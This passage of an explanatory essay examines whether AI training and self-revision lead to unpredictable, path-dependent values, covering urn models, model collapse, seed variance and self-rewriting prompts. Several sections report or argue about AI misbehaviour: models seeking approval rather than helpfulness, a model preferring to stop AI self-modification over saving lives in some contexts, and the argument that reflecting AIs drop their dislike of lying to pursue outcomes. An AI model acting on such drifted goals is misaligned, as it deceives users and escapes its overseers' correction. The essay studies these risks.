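Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar instead add a penalty for concentrating on correct solutions that resemble each other, and a modest entropy reward. They prove that the combined objective has only one maximum and that, without sampling noise, training reaches it from any starting point that gives every solution some probability. In their simulations, all three groups of correct solutions survived under a wide range of settings. Runs with different seeds ended with almost the same probabilities, so in Arthur's terms the additions made the process ergodic.

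They also analysed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. In their equations, a correct answer gains more when it is rarer, so the proportions of correct answers move towards equality, as in Page's urn that adds a ball of the opposite colour. Like an entropy reward, DPO doesn't distinguish two different methods from two wordings of the same method.

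Another option is to tie the proportions to the model as it was before this training. Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, did this for diffusion language models, which start with hidden words and fill them in over several steps. Many routes can lead to the same finished text, and the reward depends only on that text. A route that the model happens to sample slightly more often gets more positive updates and becomes more common still. They call this "trajectory locking".

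Their method trains a model toward its starting probabilities multiplied by a factor that rises with the reward. Routes with equal rewards should therefore keep their original proportions. On mathematics and programming tests, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than the starting model at every answer length they tried. If training reached its target exactly, anyone who could inspect the starting model could forecast the final proportions. Training would then reveal proportions that existed from the start, as the tosses of de Finetti's coin do, instead of creating them.

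### Retraining on generated text

Retraining on a model's own text can produce neutral drift without any reward. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses a simple case. A model records how often each word appears in a text of *M* words, ignoring context. It then writes a new text of *M* words by drawing each one at random with those frequencies. The next model learns only from the new text, and the cycle repeats. Riis points out that this is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, which population geneticists use to describe how gene variants spread or disappear by chance.

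A word that fills *k* of the *M* places in one text fills *k* places on average in the next. But it may fill none, and then no later model can use it. In a long text, a word with one place has about a 37 per cent chance of disappearing in the next generation, and a word with five places has a 0.7 per cent chance.

Eventually, one word fills every place, which is called fixation. Because a word's expected share never changes, a word that starts with *k* of the *M* places takes over with probability *k*/*M*. For example, a word that starts with 600 of 1,000 places takes over in 60 per cent of runs.

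The expected share is also constant in Pólya's urn, yet neither colour ever takes over completely, because the urn keeps its old balls. Let diversity be the chance that two words picked at random, with replacement, are different. Each new text multiplies diversity by 1 − 1/*M* on average, as Gilestro (2026) also explains in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*. If *M* is 1,000, diversity halves about every 700 generations and goes to zero.

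In a Pólya urn of *N* balls, one draw multiplies diversity by 1 − 1/(*N* + 1)² on average. The infinite product of these factors is above zero. An urn that starts with one ball of each of two colours keeps, on average, two thirds of its initial diversity as draws continue indefinitely.

Developers could get much the same protection by keeping old text. Suppose each generation adds 1,000 words to everything written before, and the next model learns from the whole collection. On average, the collection loses less than 0.1 per cent of its original diversity, no matter how many generations follow.

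Replacing only part of the text in each generation delays fixation but does not prevent it. By Riis's formula, if new text replaces a tenth of the old, the variance of a step falls to a hundredth of its value under full replacement. The steps still don't shrink with time, so one word eventually takes over, as one colour does in the urn that forgets.

Adding fresh human text in every generation prevents fixation. Gilestro calculated that the diversity preserved depends on the number of real samples, not their share of the training set. If each generation includes *m* real samples and a much larger number of generated ones, diversity settles at about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of its level in the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds, and ten preserve 95 per cent. More generated text dilutes the real samples, but it also reduces random drift in the same proportion, so the two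 effects cancel.

Preserving individual rare words takes much more real data. If a word makes up 1 in 10,000 of the real data, a batch of 10,000 real samples has only a 63 per cent chance of including it.

These results describe a network that copies perfectly, and real networks don't. Gilestro found that two small sequence-generating networks gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts. An image-generating network concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster. Retrained only on its own images, it went from 30 kinds of output to one within 15 generations, but with about 10 per cent real data it kept all 30. A consistent bias towards common outputs may also make the winner easier to forecast.

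Language models can depart even further from neutral drift. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, on its own output for nine generations with five seeds. The last generation's first 13,000 words contained 24 per cent fewer different words than the original model's. Yet the most common words also became less dominant. "The" fell from 4.9 to 1.8 per cent of longer samples, and the chance that two randomly chosen words matched fell by almost half.

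Neutral drift can't explain these changes. On average, it makes two words picked at random more likely to match, and in a text of 13,000 words it would reduce diversity by less than 0.1 per cent in nine generations. The large changes must come mainly from how the network learns and writes. They also went in the same direction for all five seeds, so anyone who had seen one run could have forecast the direction of the next.

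The direction depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable next words. Srivastava's main result used a temperature of 1, at which the model samples from its probabilities as they are. At 0.7, the number of different words fell by 95 per cent and common words became more dominant. At 1.25, the number almost tripled and common words became less dominant. At all three temperatures the model became worse at predicting human writing, so more varied output did not mean it had recovered.

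### The loop between users and models

People are part of the loop when they read a model's answers and then write text that trains later models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2025), proposes that models learn what people believe, repeat those beliefs to users, and later learn them again from what the users write. This could entrench opinions, narrow their range, and lock in false beliefs.

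They tested the idea with simulated users and with records of real conversations with GPT models. In the records, they found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of conversations after the release of new GPT versions. The hypothesis predicts such drops, but they could also occur because a new version attracts different users or because people use it for different tasks. Heckman faced a similar problem in studying unemployment.

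Even if the loop narrows opinion, its result may be predictable. Suppose 60 per cent of the relevant text supports a view, and users repeat what they read from models. If models express that view in 60 per cent of their answers, the feedback is linear and chance can decide the view's long-run share. If models nearly always give the majority view, the feedback is superlinear and the view already ahead will probably win. If models present minority views more often than their share of the text, opinions move back towards balance.

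The number of people who use the same model also matters. If a model gives the same answer to a million people and many of them repeat it, a single draw adds a great many balls. In Pólya's urn, larger additions make the final shares more extreme and harder to forecast. If a million people each asked someone different, the effect would be much smaller, because most of the chance differences between the answers would average out.

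People's choices about what to publish can also change the result. Riis compared two publishing rules in a mathematical model of text. If people publish whatever the models generate, the public text loses any patterns too long for a model with a short memory to reproduce. If they favour text that meets a quality standard such a model can't satisfy, some of the longer patterns survive. The text settled under both rules in Riis's simulation, so public text that has stopped changing has not necessarily become shallow.

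The real loop has produced only one history so far. Researchers could test whether another history would have entrenched different opinions. They could set up separate groups, as in the music experiments, and give each group its own copy of a model that learns only from that group's text.

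## How far identically trained or self-revising models end up apart

A training recipe specifies a model's architecture, its data and settings such as the learning rate. It doesn't specify the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Developers can rerun a recipe with a different seed, whereas nobody can rerun the history of the typewriter market. One finished model is a good forecast of the next if the reruns end up alike, but if they end up far apart, nobody can predict from the recipe alone which model it will produce.

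How similar two models look depends on whether one compares their weights, their outputs or their test scores. Two networks can have very different weights and behave identically, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Two models can also get the same score on a test while answering different questions correctly.

### One changed weight

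Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Both copies then trained on the same data in the same order, with every other source of randomness held fixed, so any difference at the end came from that one change. Changing a single weight early in training reliably made the copies diverge, but the same change made later did not.

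One of their main measures of divergence is the loss barrier, which is found by blending the weights of the two finished networks in proportions ranging from all of one to all of the other. The barrier is the largest amount by which a blend's loss (a measure of its errors) exceeds the two networks' losses averaged in the same proportions. A high barrier means that the two runs reached separate solutions, but those solutions could still give the same answers. The distance between the weights is a poor substitute because it correlated with the barrier in some settings but not in general.

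In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) made tiny changes to two kinds of image classifier during training and counted how many test images the changed and unchanged copies classified differently. In one kind, changes before about the 2,500th training step led to high disagreement and a large loss barrier, so the copies differed in their answers as well as their weights. Later changes had far less effect.

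Zhou and colleagues also cite a finding that two networks trained independently on the same data disagree roughly as often as each is wrong. If each misclassifies 8 per cent of images, they give different answers on about 8 per cent. Each network must then also misclassify at least half of the images the other gets wrong. Someone who has tested one network can therefore predict how many images the next will misclassify, but can identify only some of those images in advance.

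Early events matter most in Pólya's urn too, but this similarity does not show that training works like an urn. The perturbation experiments show that small early events can determine which solution training reaches, but they do not show that a behaviour reinforces itself.

Kwok and colleagues found that the outcome of training is orders of magnitude more stable when it starts from a pretrained network than from random weights, although the difference varied between tasks, and additional pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Large enough disturbances still sent stable networks to a different solution. The later stages of training therefore resemble lock-in as David defines it, because a run returns to the same region after a small disturbance but not after a large one.

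### The same scores with different answers

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten runs of a language model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs of each size used the same text and settings but different seeds. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was nearly the same across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model, which both had sudden spikes in loss during training. A developer with a few finished runs could have forecast the accuracy of another one well, apart from a small risk of an outlier.

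The individual answers were harder to forecast. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with different seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around the 1,000th training step, fell to about 0.5 by the 10,000th, and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. On a test with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two runs gave the same answer to 62.5 per cent of questions, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

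Over the same period, each run's answers moved closer to its own final answers. The runs were settling without getting closer to each other, as Pólya urns do. But de Finetti's hidden coin would produce the same records. For example, the seed might determine a run's answers through its starting weights, without the model's earlier answers making it more likely to repeat them.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that models from five of the ten seeds gave to every possible next word. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for each word and averages it using the first model's probabilities. It is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. They found that the divergence went through four phases during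 training.

| Training steps | Differences between seeds | What the models were learning |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | Hardly change | Almost nothing, as every word is about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Shrink sharply | How common each word is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Grow sharply | To use the preceding words |
| After 2,000 | Shrink slowly in the larger models | To make better use of longer passages |

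The models got better at predicting human text throughout, even while they were moving apart, because there are many different ways to improve. In the last phase, larger models came back together faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

The models agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, they ended further apart than they were before training. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that models that fitted the source of their data perfectly would all be identical. One would expect runs to reconverge if the data pull them all towards the same target, and that pull is probably weaker for words with fewer examples. The largest model they tested was tiny by current standards, so the differences on rare words might shrink in larger ones.

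Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that a model's data recipe strongly affects how often it refuses requests, but that which requests it refuses depends more on its pretraining run than on the recipe.

### When the measured effect changes sign

Averages over many answers can also differ between runs. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described in the previous section, to train the language model Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak in a group conversation or stay silent. The model wrote out its reasoning before deciding.

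Mendi and Bent tested how much the content of this reasoning affected the decision. Before training, replacing all the reasoning with meaningless filler changed 40.3 per cent of decisions, while cutting it off halfway changed 27.7 per cent. The 12.6-point difference estimates how much the content mattered. They then trained three models with a reward for correct decisions and three with a bonus for decisions that depended on the reasoning.

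| Reward | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 |

Mendi and Bent tested each of these six results across individual conversations, and all were statistically significant. Someone with only the second run in the first row would have concluded that keeping half of the real reasoning was worse than using filler, while someone with only the third would have confidently concluded the opposite.

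Testing more conversations would not have resolved this, because it only makes the estimate for one model more precise. Mendi and Bent therefore count training runs rather than test items when they compare rewards. The bonus raised the effect by 5.6 points on average, but the standard error across runs is about as large, so the six runs don't show that the bonus worked.

Part of the variation may come from how few of the sampled answers the models learned from. In the original set-up, about 15 of every 16 groups of answers produced no update because all eight answers in a group earned the same reward. The few remaining groups may therefore have had a large influence on each run.

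### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A model can also change its behaviour without changing its weights, by rewriting its system prompt, the instructions it reads before a conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models from 2024 and 2025 an empty system prompt and the tools to write a new one. Each model could test a draft in conversations with a copy of itself, then adopt or reject it. The next round started from the adopted version, so early choices could influence later ones. The process ended when the model declared itself finished or reached a limit, normally 20 versions.

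Stroganov ran each model three times with no assigned goal, three with the task of making itself happier, and three with the task of making itself better, for 54 runs in total. The table shows how many runs ended with the model declaring itself finished.

| Model | No goal | Happier | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
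| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task, all three runs had the same result, so one run was usually enough to predict whether the next would stop. But three runs are a very small sample. A model that stops in only 37 per cent of runs would still stop in all three about one time in 20.

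A model that declares its prompt finished has also not necessarily settled on a wording. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and the model never stopped revising. Its prompts stayed between about 200 and 300 words long, but typically about 30 per cent of the distinct words were new in each version. Stroganov then used 20 pairs of successive prompts from GPT-4o's runs to generate answers, and had the same model judge the answers blind. It showed no consistent preference in any of the 20 comparisons, so the revisions apparently made the answers neither better nor worse.

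Gemini-3 Pro behaved more like the cycling processes described earlier. In one run, it called itself the Prism, the Gardener, the Resonance and the Weaver, among other names, and returned to each of these several times. Each new version criticised the one before it, which encouraged further change.

Stroganov compared the final prompts by checking each for 14 families of value words, such as those for honesty, curiosity and care. The overlap between two prompts is the number of families found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. Overlap averaged 0.587 between runs of the same model and 0.476 between runs of different models. When Stroganov shuffled the model labels at random, the same-model average was about 0.493 and very rarely reached 0.587. Knowing which model is revising itself therefore helps somewhat in predicting the values it will state.

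Some of this similarity seems to come from tendencies the models had before revision. Stroganov asked five of the models, without a system prompt, to describe their values. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own description than to the other models' descriptions, though sometimes only slightly.

The figure of 0.587 mixes the three tasks, so it doesn't measure how far apart identical runs end up. Nine runs of a model form 36 pairs, and only nine of those had the same task. Some of the differences within a model must therefore come from the instructions rather than from chance.

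An early difference between identical runs can last. In two of three runs in which Grok-4 tried to make itself happier, the model kept the name Grok to the end. In the third, the first new version renamed the model "Lumen", and the final version described it only as an AI. Three runs are too few to tell whether the early renaming caused the later differences or merely came before them.

The study also can't show that the models' trained values changed, because their weights stayed the same and deleting the new prompt would restore the original model. The overlap measures which words appear in the prompts, and a model that writes "honesty" in its instructions may not act more honestly. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, but the models might still resolve a conflict between honesty and kindness differently.

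### Whether preferences grow more alike with scale

The particular run may matter less if more capable models have more similar preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They summarised each model's choices with a utility function, which gives preferred outcomes higher numbers, and found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They suggest this is because the models trained on overlapping data.

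Some of this convergence could come from the measurement. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models choose more consistently. If two models have identical preferences but half of the variance in their measured utilities is noise, those utilities will have a correlation of only about 0.5. If noise makes up a tenth, the correlation rises to 0.9, although the preferences are no more alike. Researchers would need to correct for each model's consistency to find out how much the preferences themselves converge.

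Similar choices can also have different causes. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models in four families preferred critically acclaimed films more strongly. In the OpenAI and Mistral families, the preference for acclaimed but obscure films rose sharply with model size, while the preference for well-known ones stayed flat. This pattern would appear if the larger models had simply learned more about the obscure films, but something else seems to have changed in the Anthropic and Alibaba families.

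A model's preferences also vary with its task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no context. The broad ranking hardly changed between contexts (the average correlation was 0.96), but about 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of them. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times the lowest across contexts.

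Some of the details that changed matter for safety. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for no region when it had no context or was writing a news article or Reddit post. Of the five models, it was the most sensitive to context, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, was the least. So models may choose more consistently as they become more capable, but their preferences need not become more fixed.

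In these comparisons the models only stated their choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, including an aversion to tedious work. This supports the claim that preferences become more definite as models become more capable, but not necessarily that different models' preferences become more alike.

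A preference may also have little effect outside the choice that revealed it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

Even if current models have converged on the same preferences, that would not show that those preferences were predictable beforehand. Models trained on overlapping text may resemble people in a single world of the music or opinion experiments, and another world could have agreed on something else. Similarity between models makes the next model easier to forecast from existing ones, but forecasting it from the training recipe alone requires independent reruns.

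### An experiment that could detect urn-like behaviour

To test whether training makes a model's preference for frankness over flattery reinforce itself, researchers could start many runs from the same recipe, train each model repeatedly on its own accepted answers, and measure at regular intervals how often it chooses the frank answer. The questions would have to cover several contexts, or a change of context could look like a difference between runs.

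The number of runs determines which outcomes the researchers are likely to see. The table gives the chance that every run has the same result when two results are possible.

| Number of runs | Results equally likely | One result occurs in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 50 | Practically zero | 0.5% |

The researchers would then check whether runs that are franker than average early in training stay franker, and by how much. A lead that stays the same size on average would fit linear feedback, as in Pólya's urn. A shrinking lead would suggest that the runs share a common target, and a growing lead would suggest that feedback is stronger than linear.

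Measurement error can distort this test. Suppose the true rates of frankness have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across runs, and each measurement has an error of 2.5 points. The runs that look unusually frank would then look that way partly because of measurement error, and a lead that persists would appear to shrink by a fifth. The researchers can avoid this by using half of the early answers to identify the leading runs and the other half to measure their lead.

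Even persistent differences would not distinguish an urn from a hidden coin, so the experiment also needs an intervention. The researchers could copy a partly trained model, as in the butterfly-effect study. They would briefly train one copy on frank answers and the other on flattering ones, then return both to the original procedure.

| Process | Natural early difference between runs | Difference created by the intervention |
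|---|---|---|
| All runs share one target | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| The seed fixes each run's target | Persists | Shrinks |
| Linear feedback | Persists on average | Persists on average |
| Feedback stronger than linear | Grows from near the tipping point | Grows from near the tipping point |

A difference could also persist because training has almost stopped changing the model. The researchers could check for this with a comparison group in which each model trains on answers from randomly chosen other runs, so that its own frankness has almost no influence on its training data. If differences persist or grow only among models that train on their own answers, feedback is the likely cause. Repeating the intervention at later stages would show when it stops having a lasting effect.

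Van der Wal and colleagues' study of 50 small models is a useful template, but the models may be too small to have coherent preferences. Trhlik and colleagues left out models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters because earlier work had found such preferences only above a minimum level of capability. Pretraining dozens of models of that size would be expensive, but repeating reinforcement learning from one pretrained model would be much cheaper. Mendi and Bent's runs with an 8-billion-parameter model took two to three hours each, so 50 similar runs would take 100 to 150 hours. Such an experiment would measure how far preferences diverge after a shared pretraining run, but would miss any differences that arise during pretraining.

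## Whether an AI's values could settle where no one could forecast

An AI that often has to choose between honesty and kindness might look at how it decided earlier cases. Suppose a user asks what it thinks of his first novel, which is dull. If the AI told the truth to the last few users who asked about dull novels, it may well tell him the truth too. Its early choices would then affect its later ones, as early draws do in a Pólya urn.

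### A toy model of value consolidation

Suppose the AI settles each conflict between honesty and kindness by picking one of its precedents at random, in proportion to their weights, and following it. Training supplies starting weights of 4 for honesty and 1 for kindness, and each decision adds a new precedent with a weight of 1, so the decisions follow Pólya's urn.

Honesty's final share follows the Beta(4, 1) distribution, so the chance of a share close to *x* is proportional to *x*³. The average is 80 per cent, but kindness ends up ahead in (1/2)⁴ = 6.25 per cent of runs. (The largest of four random numbers between zero and one has the same distribution, and it is below one half only if all four are.)

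With starting weights of 400 and 100, the average is still 80 per cent, but about 95 per cent of runs end between 76 and 83 per cent. Kindness ends up ahead in fewer than one run in 10⁴³. To judge how predictable such an AI is, a forecaster therefore needs to know both which value training favoured and how much a single decision changes the AI.

In both cases the AI keeps acting on both values, and only the mix stops changing. One value can take over only under a different rule. Suppose the AI draws two precedents at a time, follows them if they agree, and draws again if they don't. Each value's chance of being followed is then proportional to the square of its weight, and one value eventually decides every conflict. If honesty starts with a weight of 4 and kindness with a weight of 1, kindness has a 0.44 per cent chance of being that value, calculated using Rubin's clocks. Superlinear feedback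 makes a surprise rarer here because honesty starts well ahead. If the weights started level, each value would win half the time.

One value also takes over if old precedents fade as fast as new ones arrive, so that the total weight stays constant. Kindness then takes over in 20 per cent of runs, because its chance of doing so equals its starting share. The chance is the same whether the starting weights are 4 and 1 or 400 and 100, although with a total weight of 500 the takeover takes about 250,000 conflicts on average. A large starting stock protects against surprises in the long run only if old precedents keep their weight.

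A restoring force has the opposite effect. Suppose human reviewers decide one conflict in ten and choose kindness 60 per cent of the time. Every run then settles at 40 per cent honesty, whatever the starting weights. But if honesty starts with a weight of 4 and kindness with 1, the average share of honesty takes more than five million conflicts to fall below one half. If the reviewers decide half of all conflicts, it takes about 80.

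| How the AI settles conflicts | Starting weights | Final share of honesty | Runs in which kindness ends ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows one precedent | 4 and 1 | Random, 80% on average | 6.25% |
| Follows one precedent | 400 and 100 | Nearly always 76–83% | Practically none |
| Follows two that agree | 4 and 1 | 0 or 100% | 0.44% |
| Follows one, and old precedents fade | Either | 0 or 100% | 20% |
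| Follows one, but reviewers decide a tenth of conflicts | Either | 40% | All, eventually |

### How far real systems fit the model

The Pólya urn model doesn't apply to a language model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations, because its decisions in one conversation don't affect its decisions in the next. Its decisions in conflicts between values are therefore like tosses of a biased coin, and anyone can estimate the bias by asking the model often enough.

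Feedback requires one decision to affect the next. This can happen when developers train a model on its own accepted answers, or when a model rewrites its own instructions. It can also happen through memory, since an assistant with a record of past conversations can keep revising its estimate of what the user wants, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. AIs can also shape their successors by producing training data. In *Supervising AIs improving AIs*, Quintin Pope tentatively considers this riskier than letting AIs improve the training algorithms, because current models get most of their behaviour from their data.

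Even where decisions do become precedents, a decision about a novel may not affect one about a medical diagnosis. If an AI kept separate precedents for 100 topics, each starting at 4 to 1 in favour of honesty over kindness, kindness would end up ahead in about six of them. Nobody could say in advance which six, but the average share of honesty over all 100 topics would typically be within 2 percentage points of 80 per cent. The AI's overall values would therefore be easier to predict than its values on any one topic. They would become harder to predict if it later applied one rule everywhere and took that rule from whichever topic came up first.

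The weight of old decisions often fails to accumulate. In Tomašev and colleagues' model of personal assistants, the AI's picture of the user's values is a moving average:

new picture = (1 − λ) × old picture + λ × the user's present values.

If λ is 0.05, an observation loses half its weight within 14 updates. This is closer to the fading row of the table than to the ordinary urn, as is training with a constant learning rate, so without other forces the values could keep drifting for a long time.

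Other forces are usually present, however. Reward may favour one value in nearly every conflict. If users rate pleasant answers higher, training strengthens kindness, or something that looks like it, regardless of earlier decisions. Reasoning can also favour whichever value explains more of the AI's past choices. A steady advantage makes the long-run winner predictable, although under linear feedback the disadvantaged value can stay ahead for a very long time.

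Outside correction works as a restoring force only if the people doing the correcting have views of their own. In Tomašev and colleagues' equations, the assistant pulls its user towards its picture of the user's past values with strength α, while experience pulls the user towards the values that currently suit society with strength *w*. Suppose those suitable values change by *v* per step. Leaving out random variation, and assuming that everyone changes at the same pace, the equations put the user's steady lag behind society's needs at

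(*v*/*w*) × (1 + α/λ).

With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the lag is five times what it would be without the assistant. If experience has no pull, the assistant and the user move towards each other and stay close, but random changes in the user's views shift them both, and neither has a fixed point to return to. Asking the user whether the assistant still has the right values would then reveal very little.

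### Why small early differences might decide the outcome

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. They expect an AI's values to settle somewhere its developers did not intend. Part of their case, made in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* from the book's online supplement, is that training strengthens whichever mechanism most easily improves behaviour at the time. Squirrels hoard nuts without understanding winter, because evolution could produce an instinct to hoard much more easily than a brain that plans for descendants.

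The training data may also fit several goals equally well. An AI that wants to help users and one that wants users to say it is helpful behave alike in most training examples. They behave differently when they gain new options, just as people's taste for sugar stopped leading them to nutritious food once they could make junk food.

This gap between training and final preferences does not by itself make training runs differ. People everywhere share a taste for sugar, for example. If every run produced the same desire for approval, developers who had expected helpfulness would be surprised the first time but could forecast the next run.

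How well anyone can forecast also depends on how much detail they want. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who study early humans and know which nutrients their taste buds evolved to detect. The aliens could predict that humans would enjoy something fatty, sweet and salty, but would have no reason to predict ice cream rather than bear fat with honey and salt.

The other part of the case concerns reflection, where Yudkowsky and Soares do expect small differences to grow. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, also from the supplement, points out that an AI that can change itself will use its current preferences to decide what to change. An AI with an impulse towards curiosity but no fondness for it might replace it with explicit calculations of what information is worth, while one that happened to like being curious would keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect that, after enough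 self-modification, an AI will reach an equilibrium in which its core preferences hardly change. They therefore predict that its values will settle and that nobody can easily say where.

As evidence that small events can matter this much, they mention people they know who trace their adult philosophy to a single thought on one particular day when they were about six. These people doubt they would have had the same thought two days later. But nobody can test how they would have turned out without it. Perhaps they would have reached the same philosophy some other way, in which case the thought revealed their values instead of creating them.

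What a person would value after learning all the facts and reflecting fully may depend on the order in which they learn them. This is a related problem for the philosophical idea that people should value whatever they would value under those conditions. Suppose two books each persuade readers to distrust the other's style of argument. Someone who reads both will keep the outlook of the book they read first, even though they end up with the same information as someone who read them in the opposite order.

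Choosing a better way to reflect doesn't obviously help, because people have to use their present values to choose it. People who reached many different end states would also approve of the process that led them there. Someone who became an egoist through reading would probably consider the reading enlightening, and so would someone who became an altruist. Still, the possible end states might have a lot in common. Few routes of reflection would lead someone to spend their life eating bricks, so a forecaster could rule out many outcomes even if they couldn't pick one.

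The philosopher William MacAskill extends the argument to whole societies in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. Advanced AI could cause lock-in in several ways. A government could give an AI the goal of enforcing a constitution and keep the original copy, reloading it to check whether later versions had drifted. People who could edit their own minds might choose to obey a religious teacher and to keep wanting to obey, so they would not want to undo the change.

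MacAskill also argues that temporary control can grow into permanent control. Leaders who are secure for 10 years could use that time to make themselves secure for another 20, and then for 40 more. Their chance of keeping power forever depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, that chance is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81 per cent. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, they almost surely lose power eventually.

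His conclusion requires some predictability, because he wants people to steer the long-run future in a better direction. He favours a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who say that a feature of society locks in when the range of likely long-run outcomes becomes much smaller. Pólya's urn locks in by this definition, but not by David's, because no attractor holds its share in place. Under the definition he favours, forecasts improve sharply when lock-in happens.

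### Why different routes might lead to the same values

Starting shares stop mattering in the long run if selection consistently favours one type. Lo and Zhao (2026) prove a formal case of this in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, which models competing families of AI systems that differ in how often they help humans. Helping uses some of the resources an AI could have used to copy itself. But occasionally a failure hits every member of a family at once, and humans may then prefer to restore the systems that helped them.

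Suppose that helping uses 10 per cent of an AI's resources, that failures occur in 5 per cent of generations, and that the AIs cannot recover unless humans restore them. If humans restore only the systems that helped, the family with the highest long-run growth rate is the one that helps half of the time. However rare it was initially, this family will almost surely end up outnumbering every rival by any given factor. This happens because good and bad generations average out, so each family's average growth per generation settles at a fixed rate, and any difference in these rates eventually outweighs any difference in starting size.

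The winning family can still take a long time to prevail. If it starts a million times smaller than a family that helps a tenth of the time, then with a growth advantage of about 4 per cent per generation it needs some 330 generations to catch up. A generation in the model is one cycle of training and deployment, so at three months per cycle this would take more than 80 years.

History can matter again in this model because humans have to spend effort to find out which AIs helped. Suppose some people check perfectly and everyone else restores AIs whether or not they helped. With the figures above, selection favours no helping at all unless more than about 49 per cent of people check. Below that level, those who check spend effort and get nothing back, so checking dies out. Above it, checking can spread if it brings enough private benefit. Selection therefore makes the AIs' behaviour predictable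 for a given human response, but that response can depend on how many people checked at the start.

Lo and Zhao describe populations, but a single AI's values don't reproduce. Their result applies to one AI only if something multiplies one value's influence at a steadily higher rate than the other's, as a training reward might.

Another argument for convergence is that capable AIs will respond to reasons. An AI that notices conflicts among its goals, and understands what its developers meant, might correct its goals as it corrects false beliefs. If all capable AIs did this, they would end up with similar values.

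Yudkowsky and Soares reply that beliefs and goals differ in this respect. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate predictions, so an AI that keeps getting biology experiments wrong has a reason to improve. But an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will observe, correctly, that wanting this leads to more giant cheesecakes, so it has no similar reason to change its goal. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* they add that an AI will correct whatever it currently considers a flaw.

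Their reply is convincing for an AI that already has one settled goal. It is less decisive for an AI with conflicting values, which has to change something and may already care about consistency or about what people meant. If training produced the same strong concern for what people meant in every run, that concern would act as a restoring force and make the runs converge. Whether reasons lead to convergence therefore depends on whether the AIs from different runs share the preferences that guide their reflection.

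A commenter on the essay *Foom and Doom 2* comes close to accepting what the essay calls the "Internal Competition Argument". According to this argument, when an AI reflects, its preferences about future outcomes will displace its other preferences, such as a dislike of lying. The likely reason is that an AI aiming at an outcome has a motive to remove rules that get in the way, whereas a dislike of lying gives it no motive to remove its aims. If the argument is right, we could predict that preferences about outcomes will survive, but not which outcome the AI will aim at.

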